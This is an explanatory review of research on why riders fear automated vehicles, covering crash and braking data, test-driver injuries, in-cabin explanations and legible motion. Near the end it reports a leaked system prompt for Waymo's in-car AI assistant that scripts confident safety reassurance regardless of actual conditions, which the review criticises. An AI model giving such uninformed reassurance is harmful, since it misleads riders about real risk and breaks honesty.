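Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, compared passengers' confidence in an automated car with its engineers' confidence. Three engineers working on an automated Renault Twizy in the Netherlands rated how reliably the finished car would handle nine urban scenes. Then 62 university students and staff rode up to the same scenes in a simulator and rated how sure they were that the car could handle them. They trusted the car less than the engineers did at a crosswalk, at a roadblock and in a scene with a bus, and more at a junction and on a hill.

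In the hill scene, the engineers worried about oncoming traffic appearing from a blind spot, while the participants, who could see nothing coming, were more confident. Such a passenger would not know why the car slowed near the top. The bus scene complicates this reading, because the engineers had the same worry there, but the participants trusted the car even less than the engineers did. The benchmark is also only the opinion of three engineers about a car they had not finished.

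*Passengers' acceptance and perceptions of risk while riding in an automated vehicle*, an Australian study of real rides, gives more direct evidence on fear. The car sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and passengers' ratings of risk fell further as the number of these false detections rose. Perhaps passengers took them as a sign that the car was careful, or the detections may have caused little noticeable braking.

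Stopping for a real hazard lowers the risk from that hazard, but can increase the risk from the driver behind, who may not have seen it either.

### Waiting longer than a human driver

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* also timed how long the Autoware driving system took to pull away after the car ahead moved off. Over 120 runs, the median delay was 2.0 seconds and the longest was 2.9 seconds. The testers class 0.8 to 2.0 seconds as normal, so Autoware's median was at the slow end of that range. It had no collisions and always stopped at least 7.4 m behind the car ahead.

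The tests did not cover how passengers felt about the delay. Irritation seems more likely than fear, though a car that hesitates may also look confused. The physical risk is probably tiny. If the driver behind pulls away a second too early, accelerating at 1.5 m/s², they reach about 5 km/h and cover 75 cm, and most queues have that much room.

An automated vehicle can also create danger by waiting in the wrong place. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes a Waymo car that a routing error sent onto a freeway near San Francisco in October 2025. The car wasn't qualified to drive there, so it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Drivers went around it for more than two minutes. Then an SUV pulled out to pass and, without touching the Waymo, hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than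 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain.

### Coordinated vehicles

Engineers have long proposed that automated vehicles could drive very close together if they warned each other by radio. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains the benefit using human drivers who receive such warnings. Without warnings, each driver in a line of traffic reacts to the car in front, so the delays add up. With eight cars and a 1.2-second delay per driver, the last car starts to brake 8.4 seconds after the first. The paper implies that if the first car could alert all the others at once, the last driver would start braking after 1.2 seconds.

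Some evidence suggests that passengers would find the short gaps frightening. People who watched videos of close following rated it as risky for as long as it lasted. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* examined nearby drivers instead. They left longer margins when more of the trucks were automated, but only because of which vehicles they ended up following. The automated trucks also kept fairly long gaps between themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about tight formations. The safety argument for short gaps is based on calculations like the half-second example, not on a crash record in ordinary traffic.

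A bolder proposal is to remove traffic lights and have computers schedule vehicles through intersections, so that crossing streams of traffic pass through gaps in each other. Suppose two cars approach the crossing point at 50 km/h on perpendicular roads, one second apart. The first car clears the second one's path about half a second before the second arrives. But when the first car is 50 m away, its passenger sees the other car about 52 degrees to the side, and two seconds later the angle is still only about 58 degrees. Because the angle changes so little, the two cars look as if they are going to collide by the pilots' rule. Unlike the cyclist cutting behind a car, the passengers have not planned the crossing themselves.

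Evidence about fear at intersections concerns ordinary traffic and is mixed. Participants in Walker and colleagues' study trusted the car at a junction more than its engineers did, but some of the professional drivers on the Nissan track complained at intersections where a motion model predicted little risk.

The safety record of robotaxis at intersections also doesn't show that cars could safely weave through half-second gaps, because robotaxis achieved that record by yielding. In one count of intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed, Waymo had 8, while the human benchmark predicted 118. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal crash reports from all US operators of automated vehicles with police-reported crashes of human drivers. In collisions between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact 20% of the time, compared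 with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles in the same position.

### When a surprise causes the crash

The main objection to calling surprising behaviour safe is that it also surprises other drivers. Drivers can usually anticipate braking from what they see on the road. Someone who sees a red light, for example, slows down before the car in front does, so reaction time hardly matters. But if the car in front stops for something only its sensors have detected, the driver behind can react only to its brake lights.

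Suppose an automated car and the car behind it are travelling at 50 km/h, one second (13.9 m) apart. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², a driver who reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes just as hard hits it at about 24 km/h. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the same driver, reacting and braking as before, can stop without coming closer than 8 m. The stop is equally unexpected in both cases, so the difference comes from how hard the automated car brakes.

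In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), Zoox's cars contributed to four collisions by braking hard. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA's recall notice (2025) gives two examples of when this could happen, a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Hard braking is especially dangerous in front of a fast motorcyclist. Zoox updated the software, and NHTSA closed the case in March 2025.

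To find out how common such crashes are, researchers need the rate at which other vehicles hit automated ones from behind. The best independent figures are from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash narratives that companies must file and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas, leaving out freeways. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. For rear-end crashes between two vehicles, they found:

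| Role in the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits the vehicle ahead | 0.04 (2 crashes) | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Takes the hit from behind | 0.26 (13 crashes) | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

In 13 of Waymo's 15 crashes, the other driver ran into the Waymo. A car that almost never hits anyone would show the same imbalance however smoothly it drove, so this is weak evidence of odd braking. The rate is more informative: other drivers hit Waymo's cars 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, although the interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars may also have spent more of their time on slow streets. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data to adjust for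 this.

Other figures also show a smaller benefit for rear-end crashes. In Phoenix, Waymo's own analysis through January 2025 found a slight increase in crashes in which someone hit its car from behind, according to ScienceBlog. In the airbag count that includes the intersection figures, Waymo had 17 front-to-rear crashes compared with the benchmark's 26, too small a difference to rule out chance.

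Jang examined the braking question for all operators together. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the ratio is 1. Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking would distort this ratio by causing more hits from behind, but sees no sign of it, because automated vehicles were not stationary at impact unusually often (52%, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles). This check is weak because a car hit while still braking counts as moving, so it would miss the crashes most relevant to abrupt braking.

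Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 25 of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign, at a light or in a line of stopped cars, so it's hard to blame surprise at its behaviour. In the other 23, the Waymo was moving, yielding, or picking up or dropping off a passenger. In a couple of the 48, the car may have stopped for something that wasn't there. Waymo attributed one stop to a "potential nearby emergency vehicle". In another crash, the car braked and changed lanes for a dog.

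These counts depend on how the operators word their narratives. Jang had a language model read such narratives and decide which vehicle hit the other. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle did so in 26 cases, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. A person reading the same text may make the same mistake.

Other drivers do not seem to rear-end Waymo's cars more often than they rear-end human-driven cars, and probably do so less often. Surprising stops still cause some crashes, most clearly the four involving Zoox's cars. The Waymo data are too limited to show how many crashes a more predictable car would have avoided.

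### Injuries without a crash

A hard stop can hurt the people inside a car even if nothing hits it. In August 2026 TechCrunch published figures from the US workplace-safety agency on injuries to test drivers, the employees who sit behind the wheel while a company tests its software. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash. *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 16 of them were at Waymo's contractors and up to eight at Zoox, and attributes them to sudden braking or swerving in normal driving, without a collision.

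Some of the injuries were serious. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Another missed 175 days after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. That stop may well have been right, so an injury doesn't prove that the braking was a mistake. But Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often for things the system had wrongly detected, well over a year after the regulator closed its case.

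Without the test drivers' mileage, nobody can calculate a rate for these injuries. Test drivers spend whole shifts in the car, often with software that isn't ready for the public, so a passenger's risk per mile is probably lower. But crash rates exclude these injuries. A passenger who tenses up whenever the car brakes hard is partly afraid of the braking itself, and that fear is not irrational.

### When "unusual but safe" is fair

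Using the phrase requires evidence about the particular behaviour, under the conditions in which the vehicle does it. A low fleet-wide crash rate isn't enough, because a rare but dangerous behaviour barely changes the average. The evidence must cover harm to the driver behind and to the passenger's neck, as well as the collision that the vehicle avoided.

A moderate stop for a real hazard that the passenger can't see passes this test if the driver behind has room. A two-second pause before pulling away very likely passes too. Braking hard for a hazard that doesn't exist fails, and so does stopping in a freeway lane. Half-second gaps and unsignalled crossings are unusual and haven't yet been tested in ordinary traffic, so they can't yet be called safe, and nobody can show that passengers are wrong to fear them.

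### Whether fear fades with experience

Surprise should shrink as people learn what a car does. If the passenger at the green light learns over several rides that the car stops there 20% of the time and keeps its speed 70% of the time, the Residual Information of a stop falls from 3.81 to 1.25. Experiments would need to test whether fear falls too.

In the Australian study, 60 people aged 21 to 82 took a ten-minute ride on public roads in uncontrolled traffic. The car was a Level 3 vehicle, which drives itself under set conditions but needs a person ready to take over. Before and after the ride, they rated the riskiness of manoeuvres such as turning, accelerating and braking for an intersection. Afterwards, they rated the manoeuvres as less risky and were more accepting of the car. The researchers had expected people in the front seat to feel more at risk than those in the back, but the differences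 between seats were unclear.

People first rated an imagined ride and then a real one, so part of the drop in ratings may reflect how bad they had expected the ride to be. A single uneventful ride is also not enough to tell how people would feel after a frightening one, or whether the effect would last a week.

Walker and colleagues also measured general trust before and after their simulator session. It rose from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant increase. The simulator paused each time the car reached the difficult part of a scene, so participants came to trust the car slightly more without seeing it handle any of the nine scenes.

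Evidence on regular riders is weaker. Some feel comfortable enough to fall asleep, and worried onlookers or staff sometimes call the emergency services. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 incidents of sleeping passengers or mid-ride emergencies in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Sleeping passengers are evidently not afraid at that moment, but they may be drunk or exhausted, and people whom the cars frightened have probably stopped riding. To learn whether fear fades with experience, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first ride to their fiftieth, including those who quit along the way.

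Drivers who share the road with robotaxis may learn to follow them too closely. The truck study cites another 2026 simulator experiment, in which people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. If drivers do the same on real roads because they have come to trust automated cars, they will have less time to react when one stops without warning.

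## Not knowing why the vehicle acts, and explanations to passengers

When a taxi stops suddenly, the passenger can look at the driver. If the driver is watching a child at the kerb, the passenger learns that the stop had a reason and that the driver has seen the child. The passenger can also ask what happened or tell the driver to slow down. A robotaxi passenger has no driver to look at, ask or instruct.

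A system is opaque when people can't tell why it acts as it does. Opacity changes what a passenger can conclude from a stop but not the physical risk, because the brakes and distances are the same. A passenger who sees that the car stopped for a child knows that the danger has passed, while one who sees no reason for the stop has to consider that the software may have failed and could fail again at a worse moment.

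Waymo's designers noticed early how much passengers learn from a human driver. In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview from about 2019, Ryan Powell, who led Waymo's research on riders, gave the example of a passenger who sees the driver watching a person in a crosswalk and so doesn't need to check the crosswalk. Without a driver, the passenger loses this reassurance, even if the car has detected the person sooner than a driver would have.

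### Unknown and uncontrollable hazards

Long before robotaxis existed, psychologists found that people fear mysterious and uncontrollable hazards. The American psychologist Paul Slovic summarised the research in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one study, several groups of laypeople and a group of risk experts ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Only the experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed per year. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th.

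When researchers asked laypeople to estimate annual deaths, their answers roughly matched the statistics, so ignorance of the death rates does not fully explain the difference. Their judgements of risk depended more on other qualities of the hazard, which Slovic grouped into two factors. "Dread" covers hazards that people feel they cannot control, that could kill many at once, or that they did not choose. "Unknown" covers hazards that are new, that people cannot observe, or whose harm appears only later.

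A driverless car seems to score high on parts of both factors, dread and the unknown, since the passenger can't steer it or tell why it acts, and the technology is new. This is an inference from other hazards, and Slovic's participants, like the people in Pew's survey, were judging technologies in general rather than a particular moment on the road. In his data, dread predicted laypeople's judgements better than the unknown did. If the same holds in a robotaxi, explanations may remove only part of the fear, because a passenger who understands why the car is braking still can't stop it from braking.

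Slovic did not treat laypeople's judgements of risk as simple mistakes. People can reasonably care whether they chose a risk and whether they can do anything about it, and a death rate measures neither.

### A car that cyclists believed was driving itself

Researchers can isolate the effect of opacity by keeping a car's motion the same and changing only what people believe about who is driving. *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist* (Oskina, Farah and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with 29 cyclists, four of them in a pilot. On a closed 200-metre street at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, a Toyota Prius approached each cyclist from behind and either followed 3 m behind for the whole ride or followed for 20 seconds and overtook.

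A person drove the Prius every time. Before each ride, the researchers told the cyclist that the car was in either manual or automated mode. For the "automated" rides, they put a "self-driving" sticker on its side. Each cyclist in the main experiment rode twice without the car and eight times with it.

After each ride, the cyclists reported the risk they had felt on a scale of 0 to 100, which Oskina and colleagues call subjective risk. For objective risk, the researchers used a formula called the probabilistic driving risk field. Despite the similar name, it differs from the driving risk field of Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, which represents what a driver believes. The probabilistic version estimates the energy of a possible collision and multiplies it by the collision's probability. For a car and a cyclist it is

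$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, M_s\, \beta^2\, \lVert \Delta v \rVert^2 \, p, \qquad \beta = \frac{M_n}{M_s + M_n}$$

where $M_s$ is the mass of the cyclist, $M_n$ is the mass of the car, $\Delta v$ is the difference between their velocities and $p$ is the probability that they end up in the same place. A similar term covers hitting the kerb. If the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg and a 1,400 kg car passes 10 km/h faster, a collision would involve about 307 joules. At 5 km/h faster, it would involve about 77. The probability comes from how road users typically accelerate, so "objective" risk here is a model's estimate and not a count of accidents.

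The table shows results from Oskina and colleagues' statistical models. Subjective risk is given in points above a ride with no car, and objective risk is the difference from overtaking with the "manual" label.

| Ride | Subjective risk (points out of 100) | Objective risk (joules) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following, "manual" | +3.2 | −4.87 |
| Following, "automated" | +5.5 | −4.55 |
| Overtaking, "manual" | +4.3 | 0 |
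| Overtaking, "automated" | +5.9 | +0.64 |

The "automated" label added about 2 points out of 100 to the risk that cyclists felt, whether the car was following or overtaking. Oskina and colleagues conclude that the label made overtaking feel riskier but made no clear difference to following. The evidence for an effect on overtaking is thin. They report that "automated" overtaking felt significantly riskier than following under either label, but they report no significant difference between "automated" and "manual" overtaking, the comparison that would isolate the label's effect.

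The gap in objective risk is harder to interpret. The car had a human driver who was following lines on the road, so the label could have changed objective risk only if the cyclist or the driver had reacted to it. The cyclists did not ride measurably closer to the kerb under one label than under the other. The researchers could calculate objective risk for only 40 of the overtaking rides, and the two labels were unevenly split by speed: 14 of the 20 "automated" rides were at the slower passing speed, while 14 of the 20 "manual" rides were at the faster one. The 0.64-joule gap may therefore have nothing to do with what the cyclists believed.

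Distance had a clearer effect. Cyclists reported less risk when the car passed 3.5 m away than when it passed 1.5 m away, under either label. When the researchers asked the cyclists what had influenced their ratings, distance made up 31% of the answers, the car's size and noise 24%, its speed 20% and the driving mode 15%.

The experiment suggests that believing a car is automated adds little to felt risk when the car drives like a person. Not knowing why the car acts could still matter more for passengers. These cyclists had their backs to the car for most of each ride, so they could seldom have watched a driver, and someone was always at the wheel if they did look. In two rides, cyclists thought the car was automated although the researchers had told them it was manual, and the researchers counted those rides as automated.

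### What, why and what next

If opacity frightens passengers, an obvious remedy is to tell them what is going on. Messages can do this in several ways.

| The message states | Example | What the passenger gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the car is doing | "Braking" | Little, if they can already feel it |
| Why it is doing it | "A pedestrian is crossing" | The cause, and evidence that the car has detected the pedestrian |
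| What it will do next | "Waiting for the oncoming lane to clear" | An expectation about the next movement |

The value of a message also depends on its timing. If a passenger approaching a green light thinks there is a 2% chance that the car will stop, a stop scores 3.81 on Residual Information, a measure of surprise that Dinparastdjadid and colleagues proposed. If a voice announces the stop a few seconds ahead and the passenger now thinks it 95% likely, the score is zero. An announcement after the stop is too late to prevent the surprise, but it can still rule out a malfunction.

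A vehicle can't explain emergency braking in advance. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes 2.8 seconds to say, while an emergency stop from 50 km/h on a dry road takes about 1.7 seconds. The vehicle shouldn't delay braking to finish the sentence. Spoken explanations can therefore come before planned manoeuvres, such as a turn or a stop for a pedestrian well ahead, but they have to come after the hardest braking.

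### The early experiments

Much of the research on the content of explanations goes back to *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015), published before driverless taxis were in public service. Participants drove a simulator with automatic braking, a form of driver assistance that left them responsible for the car. Just before the car braked by itself, they heard a message about what it was doing ("The car is braking"), which the researchers called "how" information, a message about the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), or both.

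Drivers who heard only the "how" message drove poorly. Drivers preferred the "why" message and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but also reported more negative feelings. Some unease may be acceptable for a person who has to take over, because being alert helps them drive safely. A robotaxi passenger doesn't have to take over, so the unease would not have that benefit.

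Haspiel, Du and colleagues studied the timing of explanations in *Explanations and Expectations* (2018). Eight people rode in a simulated automated vehicle under four conditions. Their ratings suggested that they trusted the car more when the explanation came before the action than after it, but the sample was too small for this to be more than tentative evidence. Most of the same group followed up with 32 people in *Look who's talking now* (2019). Explanations before the action again went with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but anxiety and mental workload did not differ between the conditions.

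The anxiety result matters because researchers often measure trust and then call explanations reassuring, but passengers can trust a vehicle more and still be just as afraid in a particular moment.

### Too many messages

A car that explains everything interrupts its passengers constantly. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested whether a more selective system would be better. Forty-one people rode in the passenger seat of a simulated automated car, wearing a virtual-reality headset that also let them see their own phones. Each person experienced six kinds of event under two systems. One played a recorded message as soon as any event occurred. The other played the same message at once, played it 20 seconds later or stayed silent, depending on choices the researchers had made in advance for each combination of event and passenger activity.

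After every event, participants gave ratings from 1 to 7. Each cell below lists the constant system's rating first and the selective system's second.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective system | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | No message | 4.7 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 1.5 | 4.7 / 2.4 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | No message | 4.4 / 4.6 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
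| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Message at once | 6.1 / 6.1 | 1.9 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | 20 seconds later | 4.2 / 5.2 | 4.0 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | 20 seconds later | 4.1 / 5.0 | 4.3 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 4.8 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | No message | 3.7 / 5.2 | 4.4 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 2.4 |

Participants found delayed messages less interrupting and more appropriate than undelayed ones, and about as useful. When the system stayed silent about the pedestrian crossing, the usefulness rating fell from 4.7 to 2.4, even though participants were watching the road and could see the pedestrian. The ratings also contain some noise. In the emergency-vehicle event, both systems played the same message at the same moment, but participants rated it as slightly more interrupting under the selective system.

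In comments afterwards, some participants said that hearing about a pedestrian they could already see confirmed that the car had seen the pedestrian too. One said silence removed "useful evidence that the system detected the event", while another did not need narration of things that were obvious through the windshield. Those who wanted the messages and those who did not seem to have differed mainly in how much they trusted automated vehicles beforehand. The more someone trusted them at the start, the more they favoured the selective system, with a correlation of 0.79 for appropriateness. Average trust was almost the same under the two systems (4.95 and 4.96).

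Hamid and colleagues therefore recommend separating the acknowledgement from the explanation. A short message could confirm that the car has detected the pedestrian, and the car could give the details later or not at all. Some participants also asked for a setting to make the car quieter.

The researchers did not ask how dangerous the events felt. Their closest measure was pupil size, which increases with arousal and mental effort. During the pedestrian event, participants' pupils widened by 0.16 mm when the car was silent and shrank by 0.06 mm when it played the message. Perhaps hearing that the car had noticed the pedestrian calmed them. But this is weak evidence that messages reduce fear, because pupils also respond to the brightness of the scene, and Hamid and colleagues conclude only that people kept reacting to the road without narration. The participants were also all between 19 and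 30, and most had no experience of automated vehicles.

### Wrong explanations

Confirmation is useful only if it is accurate. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) studied errors in a car's messages by showing 232 people videos of a simulated automated car in situations such as passing a cyclist, avoiding a crash or coping with a flat tyre. Each person watched nine situations three times. The car drove identically and correctly each time, and only the message, shown on the dashboard and played through a speaker, changed.

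In the accurate version, the message might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The worst version got both wrong, for example "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" while the car was slowing for a pedestrian. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10, except for the last row.

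| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car in this situation | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People disliked the wrong explanations and also lost confidence in the car's driving, although the driving hadn't changed. Confidence fell by another 0.45 points when the wrong explanation described an action that would have caused a crash.

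Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that errors in the explanation affected ratings of the driving, but that reaction is sensible if the same system produces both. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 1% chance that the car's perception is faulty, and that a car would give a wrong message half the time if its perception were faulty and 2% of the time if it were working. After one wrong message, the passenger's estimate of the chance of a fault should rise to about 20%. If a separate program writes the messages, and its mistakes don't depend on how well the car's perception works, the same error is no evidence about the driving. Passengers cannot tell which kind of system their car has.

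The study shows that a system that guesses at reasons can make good driving look bad, but the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Two-thirds of the messages contained an error, far more than any company would tolerate, and participants could compare versions of the same scene. Every video had some explanation, so the results can't show whether an accurate message is better than none. Even with accurate messages, only 37% would have relied on the car.

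### Passengers who cannot see the screen

Much of the work on explanations relies on visual displays, which blind passengers cannot use. People with visual impairments stand to gain more from driverless cars than most, since many of them cannot drive. But they also have less information when the car does something unexpected, such as stopping suddenly, because a sighted passenger can look out of the window for the reason.

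Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, compared three amounts of spoken and other audible information. Their 35 participants, 12 of whom had visual impairments, each watched or listened to three six-minute videos of the same automated ride through a city, open country and a stretch of highway. The sparsest version had only safety-relevant sounds, such as a signal that the ride was starting. The middle version added what the car was doing and updates on the route. One message warned that there might be frequent stops at crossings and traffic lights in the next part of the trip. The fullest version also described sights along the way and the car's surroundings at the destination.

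Average trust rose from 3.10 out of 5 with the least information to 3.97 with the middle amount, and was 3.94 with the most. Ratings of the system's practicality increased more among participants with visual impairments than among sighted participants between the least and middle amounts, but participants with visual impairments rated the version with the most information as less practical than the middle one. Colley and colleagues conclude that passengers reach a saturation point at about the middle level.

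The effect on felt safety was weaker. The amount of information made a difference in an overall test, but no difference between pairs of versions was statistically significant. The 12 participants with visual impairments also varied a great deal in what they wanted. One wanted to switch off the sightseeing. Another, who was blind, wanted much more information, including the car's current pace and the percentage of the trip completed. A third wanted to hear the signals more than two seconds before each manoeuvre.

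An online video cannot reproduce the forces of a moving car, which matter most to someone who can't see, so real rides could give different results. Blind passengers may need explanations most for sudden stops and swerves.

The study is also relevant to sighted passengers, because someone reading a phone doesn't see the vehicle's screen or the road but can still hear sounds.

### Messages that add to the fear

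Explanations can frighten people even when they are accurate. One sighted participant in Colley and colleagues' study felt more anxious because of the messages about driving. Once the car was announcing pedestrians, any pedestrian it didn't announce promptly might be one it hadn't detected. A car that never announces anything doesn't create this worry. If passengers take a message as evidence that the car has seen something, they will take a missing message as evidence that it hasn't, so a system that announces only some hazards needs to choose them by a rule that passengers can understand.

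A message can also alert passengers to a danger they had not noticed. A passenger who is reading may not look up when the car slows gently, but from the message "Slowing for a cyclist in your lane" they would learn that a collision was possible. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, participants' comfort in relying on the car fell by 0.43 points for each extra point of danger they perceived in a scene, after allowing for how accurate the explanation was. A message that makes a routine slowdown seem dangerous could also make passengers less comfortable.

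The harder case is an abrupt stop that the passenger has already felt. The message replaces the worry that the car is malfunctioning with the worry that it nearly hit somebody, and which is worse probably depends on the passenger. A message about a real hazard makes the passenger's sense of danger more accurate, even when it makes the ride less pleasant. Koo and colleagues found that drivers felt worse when they heard both "how" and "why", which suggests that explanations can make a ride less pleasant, but those drivers had a car to control. A direct test would put passengers through the same stop for a hidden hazard, with and without a message, and ask how dangerous it felt.

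### What robotaxi cabins tell riders

Waymo's cars show passengers a simplified picture of what the sensors detect. The design that Powell described in the Google interview showed the car's path in green and nearby vehicles as flat blue rectangles. It drew pedestrians and cyclists from laser measurements so that riders could see their arms and legs moving. An earlier version also drew vehicles from laser measurements, but the lasers reflect only off the sides that face the car, so the vehicles looked half finished. The designers worried that riders would doubt how well the car understood the road, so they switched to rectangles, which show less of the sensor data. The picture is designed for riders and doesn't exactly match what the driving software uses.

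The screen also shows messages. In an example from Waymo (2019), a car that has been stopped for longer than usual displays "yielding to pedestrians", which gives both the action and the reason. Google Design reports that Waymo uses sound sparingly, for moments such as sudden braking for something the passenger can't see. Riders with impaired vision could turn on extra voice messages, for instance when the car passes through certain intersections. These descriptions are seven years old, and the screens have changed since, but the basic approach has spread. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the robotaxi that Uber, the car maker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro are developing shows passengers what it detects, its planned path, and manoeuvres such as yielding to pedestrians or changing lanes.

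Some evidence from real roads suggests that such displays help. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, used mixed-reality displays in real vehicles and found that showing passengers what the car had perceived improved their trust and sense of safety, even without any explanation of causes. Similarly, people in Hamid and colleagues' study commented that they cared more about knowing the car had noticed something than about the details.

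Newer cabins give riders more control over how much they see. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes three screens in the company's latest vehicle, the Ojai, whose content depends on which seats are occupied. A rider can choose Calm Mode, which dims the screen and shows only minimal trip information. This suits people who already trust the car, and some of Hamid and colleagues' participants asked for this kind of setting. But a nervous rider who chooses it to feel calmer would presumably also lose most of the explanation when the car does something strange.

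The Ojai also has a voice assistant based on Gemini, Google's AI model. Riders can press a button and ask it to change the temperature, recommend a coffee shop or have the car pull over. Waymo says the assistant works independently of the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data, so it can't tell riders why the car has just braked, though they might well expect it to.

Waymo seems to have planned for this question. Before the assistant came out, Jane Manchun Wong found a version of its instructions in the code of Waymo's app and published them on her site, wongmjane, in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. Under those instructions, the assistant must never explain, confirm or comment on what the car is doing in real time. If a nervous rider asks whether something is safe, or remarks that another car seems close, the assistant should acknowledge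 the feeling and then give a short, confident statement about safety. The example reply assures the rider that the car can see all around and keeps a safe distance. The released version may follow different instructions.

The ban on explanations makes sense because an assistant with no driving data could only guess, and Kaufman and colleagues' results show that wrong explanations reduce confidence in the car. The scripted reassurance is harder to defend. A rider who asks about a close pass would hear the same reply whether the gap was two metres or twenty centimetres. The reply may soothe the rider, but it would do so equally well if the car were driving badly, which can lead to misplaced trust.

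A compromise would be to give the assistant the status messages that the cabin screen already shows. It could then answer "Why did we stop?" with "yielding to pedestrians" when that message is on the screen, and otherwise say it doesn't know. This would be most useful to riders who can't see the screen.

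## Showing intent through movement

Screens and voice messages in the cabin don't help pedestrians at the kerb, who mostly judge whether a car will stop by watching how it moves. Researchers use the term "implicit cues" for information in the vehicle's motion, such as early braking, and "explicit cues" for lights, text or sounds added for people outside.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

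The theory of motion that shows intent comes from work on robot arms. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this difference to handwriting. People write in a diary from habit and with little effort, but they form their letters more carefully when somebody else has to read them.

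Both properties can be written as probabilities. The observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently, so every path $\xi$ has a cost $C[\xi]$, such as its length, and costlier paths are exponentially less likely. Among the paths that lead to a goal $G$,

$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto e^{-C[\xi]}$$

The most predictable path is therefore the cheapest one. For legibility, the observer has seen only the part of the path from the start $S$ to the current point $Q$, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each goal is:

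$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(\xi_{S \to Q} \mid G)\,P(G)$$

Here $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. To get $P(\xi_{S \to Q} \mid G)$, the model compares all the paths to $G$ that begin with the observed part with all the paths to $G$. If we count only the cheapest path in each group, the rule becomes

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(G)\,e^{V_G(S) - V_G(Q)}$$

where $V_G$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from a given point. A goal becomes more likely the more the movement so far has reduced the cost of getting there.

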